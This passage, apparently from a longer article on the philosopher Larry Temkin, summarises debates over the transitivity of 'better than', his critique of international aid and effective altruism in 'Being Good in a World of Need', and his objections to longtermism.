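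Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, showed that his proof was circular, because it assumed expected utility theory, which already includes continuity. They then supplied a better proof of nearly the same result. Take five outcomes, from a (the best) to e (a disaster). Suppose b is as good as a gamble on a and c, c is as good as a gamble on b and d, and d is as good as a gamble on c and e. Substituting each gamble into the one before shows that b is as good as a compound gamble that may end in e. If every gamble is fifty-fifty, the chance of disaster is one in eight.

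Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call giving up transitivity "a desperate measure". They point out that substitution is controversial, and suspect that the real mistake is to assume continuity at every small step. Some decision theorists would accept the result, since people run small risks of death whenever they cross a busy road to reach a bargain. But continuity is supposed to bind every rational person, and someone who refuses such a risk isn't obviously irrational.

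### Defences of transitivity

John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, told Temkin that intransitive betterness was logically impossible. He thinks transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives, including "taller than". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend a general version of this claim. It sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. They think the same pattern holds for "flat", "silly" and every other adjective that comes in degrees.

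Temkin is willing to let Broome reserve the phrase "better than" for a relation that is transitive by definition. He is interested in which of two outcomes we have most reason, from an impartial point of view, to rank as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing those two. If reasons of that kind can run in a circle, the problem remains whatever we call the relation. Kraut agrees that transitivity is not a matter of meaning, and gives the example of three baseball teams. A always beats B through better pitching, B always beats C through better batting, and C always beats A through better strategy. There is a good case for calling A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

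Michael Huemer, on his blog Fake Nous, offers arguments that don't depend on the word "better" alone. In the money pump argument, people who think A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A will pay a little for each trade up and end where they began, but poorer. Kraut replies that they can refuse to keep paying. Huemer's other argument is more troubling. It involves four pains, each worse than the one before, yet the first is worse than the fourth. Suffering the second and fourth must be worse than suffering the first and third, because the second is worse than the first and the fourth is worse than the third. But suffering the first and third must also be worse than suffering the second and fourth, because the first is worse than the fourth and the third is worse than the second. Temkin could deny that making every part worse always makes the whole worse, but he would then be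 giving up another obvious principle.

Huemer also tries to explain why so many people deny that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture. He argues that our feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers, so a billion years of mild pain doesn't feel a thousand times as bad as a million. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that the badness really adds up, because people who rightly thought that separate itches never combine would have the same feelings.

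*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Jacob Nebel, 2018) poses the most serious challenge because it doesn't assume transitivity. It relies only on the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Nebel starts with a life that contains a year of agony and just enough ecstasy, say three years, to be neither good nor bad overall. The next life has the same ecstasy but two years of slightly milder pain, the next has four years of still milder pain, and so on. Each life seems worse than the one before, and the fourth, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. Every later life must then be bad too, including the final one, which has three years of ecstasy and some 33 million years of something like a hangnail. But the first life seems worse than the final one, so it must also be bad, which contradicts Nebel's stipulation that it is neither good nor bad.

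Temkin could reply that, on an Essentially Comparative View, there may be no fact about how bad a life is by itself. But then it is hard to say that even a month of nothing but pain is simply bad, and giving up that claim is a much bigger loss than giving up transitivity. Nebel also argues that Temkin's own account of betterness in terms of reasons commits him to the principle about bad things.

If the chain of pains contains a mistake, we should be able to say where. Nebel tentatively suggests that the chain resembles the ancient paradox in which we remove a man's hairs one at a time and never find the hair that makes him bald. Temkin devotes a chapter to this comparison, and Kraut thinks Temkin wins the argument. We can accept that one hair marks the line between bald and not bald, but that gives us no reason to believe that doubling the length of a pain stops making things worse at some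 point in the chain.

Kraut himself doubts how much any of this matters in practice. Temkin's real-life example is a choice between no fireplace, one for $800 that would heat his den, and one for $1,100 that would also heat his study. The second fireplace seemed worth the extra $300, and the first seemed worth $800, yet $1,100 seemed too much for something he would rarely use. Kraut thinks Temkin just didn't know how often he would light it, which is a more likely explanation than that the values of the three options are intransitive.

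In Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012), Cowen writes that people who believe in transitivity will expect many piecemeal improvements to add up to something desirable, while those who don't will rely less on cost-benefit analysis of one policy at a time. Another of Temkin's examples, which Huemer retells, shows how such improvements could fail to add up. One person faces 1,000 days of pain, and we can instead give one day of pain to each of 1,010 people. Spreading the burden seems better. But if we make the same choice for 1,000 people in turn, each of the 1,010 ends up with 1,000 days of pain, and we have added ten victims and spared nobody. Defenders of transitivity can say that each day of pain matters more when the same people have already had many others, so the later choices were not improvements. Even so, an official who judged each choice in isolation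 would approve all 1,000.

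## Effective altruism and Being Good in a World of Need

Temkin thought like an effective altruist before the movement existed. When people came to his door collecting for local causes, he invited them in and explained that he admired their work but would not give, because saving children's lives was more important. He gave instead to international relief and development organisations such as Oxfam, and looked for those that saved the most lives for the money.

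At Rice, Temkin taught obligations to the needy every year in his introductory course. Students there could skip one meal a week and have its price donated to Oxfam. When the class finished the topic, Temkin left the room while the students took up an anonymous collection, and he matched whatever they gave. He told Then Do Better that this raised more than $10,000 in some years.

Temkin always based his case for aid on more than doing the most good. In *Thinking about the needy, justice, and international organizations* (Temkin, 2004), he also appealed to virtue and duty. A generous person would give, and he thought a duty to help could be stronger than a duty not to do wrong. For example, it is wrong to steal your brother's candy bar, but much worse to let a child drown. Since virtue, duty and good results all seemed to favour giving, he had little reason to ask what to do if they conflicted.

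When effective altruists began to organise at universities, Temkin was an obvious choice of speaker. He helped launch chapters of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, at Manchester with Singer and at Princeton with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He also spoke for similar groups at Harvard.

Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2015, had told Temkin several times that people like Singer were doing more harm than good. Temkin respected Deaton but thought this preposterous. On 3 April 2016, Deaton repeated the claim at a dinner at Temkin's house. Parfit and Jeff McMahan answered, in almost the words Temkin had always used, that it couldn't be true. As the host, Temkin mostly listened, and it struck him that philosophers with no data were telling a development economist that he was wrong about the facts.

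The date comes from *When Helping Does More Harm Than Good*, a Templeton Foundation podcast in which Temkin retells the story. His two accounts agree about the argument and the sleepless night that followed. In one he woke up determined to write a book, and in the other he had found a new subject for his Uehiro Lectures, which he had planned to give on justice, inequality and global health. He gave the lectures at Oxford on 6, 8 and 10 November 2017, and published an article from the third in 2019 and the book in 2022. The dinner gave him a good reason to look at the evidence, though Deaton's expertise didn't determine what the evidence would show.

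### The Pond Example and the expensive watch

In a 1972 article, Singer asked readers to imagine that you are walking alone past a pond where a child is drowning, and that saving the child will ruin your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you must do it. Singer explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do so. Children far away are dying of hunger and disease, and a donation that costs no more than the clothes might save one of them. Singer concluded that we ought to give, and that distance makes no difference.

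On the night of the dinner, Temkin thought of twenty or more variations. In one, a tyrant on a bridge won't let you reach the child unless you hand over a gun, which the tyrant will use to shoot five other people. In another, the tyrant only wants money, but will spend it on guns. Temkin thought you should still save the child in some of these cases and clearly should not in others. He then had to work out which cases were like giving aid.

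Another variation concerns what a good person would do even if the charity works perfectly. You are wearing a $5,000 watch that a rich uncle left you, and jumping in to save the drowning child will ruin it because the clasp takes too long to undo. You are about to jump anyway when you realise that you could sell the watch and give the money to a charity that would save two children. You call the emergency services, go to work, and later sell the watch and donate the money. The child drowns, and your donation saves two others.

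If all that matters is doing the most good, you acted correctly. Temkin thinks there would be something deeply wrong with anyone who could do this. He thinks that coming face to face with someone in need creates a special duty to help, and that a virtuous person would feel that duty. Marcos Picchio (2023), in a review also titled *Being Good in a World of Need*, considers this the book's crucial insight, because followers of Singer had conflated the duty to rescue with the general duty to do good. If we are sure we must save the child in the pond partly because the child is right in front of us, the example can't make us equally sure that we must donate. Temkin still thinks we have strong duties to people far away.

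A consequentialist can reply that people who stop to calculate beside ponds will usually do harm, so it is best for everyone to have the habit of jumping in. This explains why we would not want someone who calculates as a neighbour. But it implies that letting the child drown was the better act on this occasion, when the calculation was right, and many people will still deny that. The example is less damaging to effective altruists who accept moral limits on doing the most good, since they could count the duty to rescue among those limits.

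### How aid might do harm

Temkin's most disturbing worry is that aid can reward the people who cause the suffering. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, hundreds of thousands of refugees fled to camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. Many of the killers fled with them and came to control the camps, so supplies meant for refugees also sustained the killers. Temkin calls Goma perhaps the worst ethical disaster in the history of international aid. It is a real case like that of the tyrant on the bridge, though most aid doesn't go to camps controlled by an armed group.

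Governments can take a share in less visible ways, such as charging for permits, demanding jobs for their supporters or taxing the people who receive aid. Temkin's example is Syria, which made United Nations agencies change their money at an artificial official rate. At one point, he says, the regime gained 51 cents from every aid dollar. Giving cash directly to poor people doesn't remove the problem, because a government can tax that too.

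Aid can also do harm when nobody is corrupt. In his 2019 article *Being Good in a World of Need*, Temkin asks what an agency's local staff would otherwise be doing. Agencies want talented, reliable people and can pay more than a poor country's government. A nurse may leave a public hospital to work on one disease, or an engineer may become an agency's driver. Donors hear about the agency's patients but not about those the nurse would have treated. Temkin grants that the agency may still do more good than harm, and that workers who later emigrate may send money home.

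Deaton's own argument is that aid can make governments less responsive to their citizens. Citizens who pay taxes expect something in return, and a government that needs their money has to listen to them. A government can ignore its citizens if foreign money pays for much of what it does, and it can blame foreign agencies when the clinics they run fail. Deaton thinks lasting development depends on governments responding to their citizens, so aid could leave a country worse off even if it builds clinics and roads.

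Temkin points out, in the abstracts on the Uehiro Oxford Institute page, that charities may miss such harm because they have every incentive to emphasise their successes and not to look for their failures. Outside evaluators may be unable to measure the indirect effects. This is a good reason to trust a charity's own reports less, but the missing evidence doesn't show that such harm exists.

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019) that Temkin had offered almost no evidence. He counted more than 150 uses of words such as "may", "might" and "possible" in Temkin's article. Temkin had said that gathering the data was a job for social scientists. MacAskill answered that they had already gathered a great deal of it, and that Temkin relied almost entirely on one chapter by Deaton. He also noted that foreign companies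 can drain away skilled staff and bribe officials, yet few people conclude that we should stop buying goods made in poor countries.

He then argued that Deaton's doubts mostly concern aid from one government to another, especially aid meant to produce economic growth. Economists who trust the statistical studies tend to find that such aid has a small positive effect on growth, and he thinks those who distrust the studies should be agnostic. Effective altruists mostly support private charities working on health, where the record is much better. International aid paid a third of the cost of eradicating smallpox, which has saved over 60 million lives since 1980. Deaton himself accepts that aid for health has saved millions.

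MacAskill's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has recommended the foundation for years. MacAskill says it may save a life for as little as a few thousand dollars. The foundation's partners check the nets every six months for two and a half years, and over 80 per cent are still hanging after the first six months. MacAskill concedes that the nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance and that the charity may take skilled workers from elsewhere. But he thinks there is a very strong case that it does much more good than harm.

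The book came out three years after this exchange, and Picchio thinks it only partly meets the objection. In a footnote, Temkin suggests that most development economists would see only a difference of degree between official aid and private charity, but he cites no one who says so. Deaton does observe that a charity's clinic may free a government to spend its own money on something else. Picchio accepts that this could happen, but doesn't think it has been shown to happen often enough to matter. Temkin keeps asking what follows if Deaton is right, but Picchio would rather ask when Deaton is right.

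That is the better question for a donor. Deaton's mechanism is most plausible where foreign money makes up a large part of a government's budget, and much less plausible for a few million dollars' worth of bednets. Temkin's argument about staff applies to health charities too, but we would have to count the nurses lost to them before we could say how much it matters.

MacAskill's last point is that Singer's argument is really about luxuries. Even if all aid to poor countries failed, we could not buy a bigger house with a clear conscience, because the money could do good elsewhere. He estimates, with great uncertainty, that $10,000 could spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages. Temkin would agree that we can't just keep the money. He has argued only that it is much harder than he once thought to know how to help people in need, and has never said that the rich may ignore them.

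### Each-we dilemmas

Temkin thinks that supporting only the charities that do more good than harm could be right for each donor but wrong for all donors together. This would be an each-we dilemma, a term Parfit used in *Reasons and Persons*, in which each person does what is best individually but all together bring about a worse result. For example, each fisherman gains by catching more fish, whatever the others do, but together they destroy the stock on which they all depend.

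Temkin argues that people who are all trying to produce the best outcome can face the same problem as fishermen who are looking after themselves. He begins with a belief he discussed in *Rethinking the Good*, that it is better to spread a burden thinly over many people than to impose a smaller total burden on a few. Suppose an aid group can relieve the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years or of 4 million people for one week. The second option prevents more hunger in total, 4 million weeks against 2.6 million. Most people still prefer the first, because it transforms lives.

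Temkin then imagines Uhuru, who sees a child drowning in a reservoir that supplies a million people. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in at once, the watch battery will pollute the water very slightly. Temkin also supposes that 30,000 other people each face the same choice. In *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, Matthew Clark and Theron Pummer assign numbers to the burdens.

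| Rescuers | If they take off their watches first | If they dive in at once |
|---|---|---|
| One | One child bears a burden of 10,000 | A million people bear a burden of 1 each |
| 30,000 | 30,000 children bear a burden of 10,000 each | A million people bear a burden of 30,000 each |

To a single rescuer, diving in seems better. But when 30,000 do it, far more people suffer, and each suffers three times as much as one of the children would have. Temkin thinks that donors may be in the same position. One person's gift may save a life, and its effect on how a government treats its citizens is too small to measure, but millions of gifts could badly weaken the government. On Temkin's reading of Deaton, we may have to give less because so many other people are giving, whereas Singer had suggested that we may have to give more because others give too little.

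Clark and Pummer object to the belief about spreading burdens. They imagine ten people at levels 1 to 10. We can raise the first nine by 2 each, but the tenth will fall from 10 to 2. The levels will then run from 2 to 11, so each position, from worst-off to best-off, will be 1 higher than before. If it doesn't matter who occupies which level, this is plainly an improvement. Temkin's principle implies that it is not, because one person loses 8 so that nine others can gain only 2 each. Clark and Pummer think that impartiality requires us to ignore who occupies which level. Temkin has long denied this, and he meant his story of the two infinite worlds to show that we must sometimes ask how particular people fare.

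They also show that his dilemma is impossible if each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness, as it does on the Internal Aspects View. Take the best outcome that a group can bring about together. If one member could improve on it by acting differently, the group could have brought about something better, so it would not have been the best outcome after all. There is therefore always at least one way for everyone to act that is best both individually and collectively. People can still get stuck in a worse pattern because nobody gains by changing alone, but they can solve that problem by coordinating. Coordination doesn't help Temkin's rescuers, because each still does better by diving in, whatever the others have agreed to do.

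MacAskill's objection is simpler. In the reservoir example, each dive does more harm than good in total, since a million burdens of 1 add up to more than one burden of 10,000. The dilemma arises only because we ignore that total when we consider a single dive. If a bednet donation does more good than harm even when we count all its tiny effects, then a million such donations will too.

He admits one exception, in which harm grows faster than the number of donations, but knows of no evidence for it. Suppose that every donation does 10 units of good, and that the total harm is the square of the number of donations. The first donation does 10 units of good and 1 of harm. Ten donations do 100 of each, so the last five cancel the net benefit of the first five. Even this need not be an each-we dilemma. The sixth donation adds 10 units of good and 11 of harm, so a donor who knew that five people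 had already given would see that it was better not to. Deaton's worry could be correct in this form even if we don't accept Temkin's views about spreading burdens. Donors would need to find out what aid has already done to a country's government, as well as what their own gift will buy.

In *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, Theodore Lechterman reaches a similar conclusion, although he finds Temkin's critique convincing. He thinks a charity that improves health but slowly weakens a country's institutions is not really effective, just as a diet of sugar is not effective nutrition even though sugar gives people energy for an hour. He would also judge charities by their effects on institutions, and suggests that donors might do best for now to fund research into how to measure those effects.

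Temkin would not simply stop giving, even if Deaton were right. The countries that need the most help already have bad governments, and withdrawing aid would leave people to suffer now in the hope that their governments eventually improve. The expected benefits might justify this, but Temkin compares it with giving up the search for survivors several days after an earthquake because the money would save more lives elsewhere. He even thinks we should sometimes help people in desperate need when this may ultimately do more harm than good. This is hard to accept if the harm falls on other people who are just as desperate, since compassion is a reason to protect them too.

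Temkin advises dividing our collective effort between emergency relief, development, and long-term political change, including changes to the rules of international trade. He also thinks that money will usually do more for poor people in well-governed countries. David O'Brien (2025), in a review titled *Being Good in a World of Need*, calls the book a "patient, careful, and rigorous case" that the duties of the affluent are far more complex than many effective altruists suppose.

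### Longtermism

By 2022 many leading effective altruists had also moved away from aid and towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Temkin did not like this direction. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the risk of human extinction by one in a thousand is worth a billion lives in expectation, and even extreme poverty can look like a minor problem by comparison.

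Temkin's former student Nick Beckstead helped make the case for this view in his doctoral thesis. Temkin told Then Do Better that the thesis was brilliant and hugely influential, but that it treated expected utility theory as the fundamental principle of rationality. Temkin had questioned that theory's axioms in much of *Rethinking the Good*. He agreed with longtermists that moral philosophers had neglected future generations until Parfit made them pay attention. But he would not neglect people in need now because of a calculation whose premises he thought were probably false.

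In Marginal Revolution's *Larry Temkin takes half a red pill* (2022), Tyler Cowen describes a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's population and a 49 per cent chance of losing everyone. He thought Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, seemed willing to take it. Each bet raises the expected population by 2 per cent, so someone who maximises expected population should keep betting. After ten bets the expected population is 22 per cent larger, but the chance that anyone is alive is about one in 840. Cowen doubts that Temkin would play. Many longtermists would refuse too, so the example counts against maximising expected value without limit rather than against caring about the future.

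Temkin also asked why longtermists care so much about humans in particular. If the aim is to maximize happiness, it might be cheaper to breed cockroaches that can feel pleasure and send them into space. He suspects people reject this idea because they value things like art and achievement, which no amount of insect pleasure could outweigh. A longtermist who agrees can still want humanity to survive, but cannot justify every priority by adding up happiness.

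Temkin also doubts that human extinction would matter as much as longtermists think. He argues that the universe is vast and probably contains many other beings with lives at least as good as ours, so our disappearance might make little difference to its overall value. This is his weakest objection, because a trillion good lives add just as much value whether or not there are others elsewhere, unless each additional life adds less value as the total number grows. The existence of such beings is also only a guess, and a poor reason to be relaxed about losing the only civilisation we know of.

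Even so, Temkin told Yeoh that effective altruists were "on the side of the angels". If $30,000 can either treat one person with AIDS or save twenty lives with oral rehydration tablets, he feels the pull of saving the twenty, as they do. Temkin stresses that most of the arguments in *Being Good in a World of Need* are compatible with the broad spirit of effective altruism, as Brian Berkey noted in his review for *Ethics*. In a 2018 message that Clark and Pummer quote, Temkin wrote that trying to do the most good is likely to be permissible and laudable, but that he didn't believe it was the most laudable thing to do, or that a truly good person would always be motivated by it.
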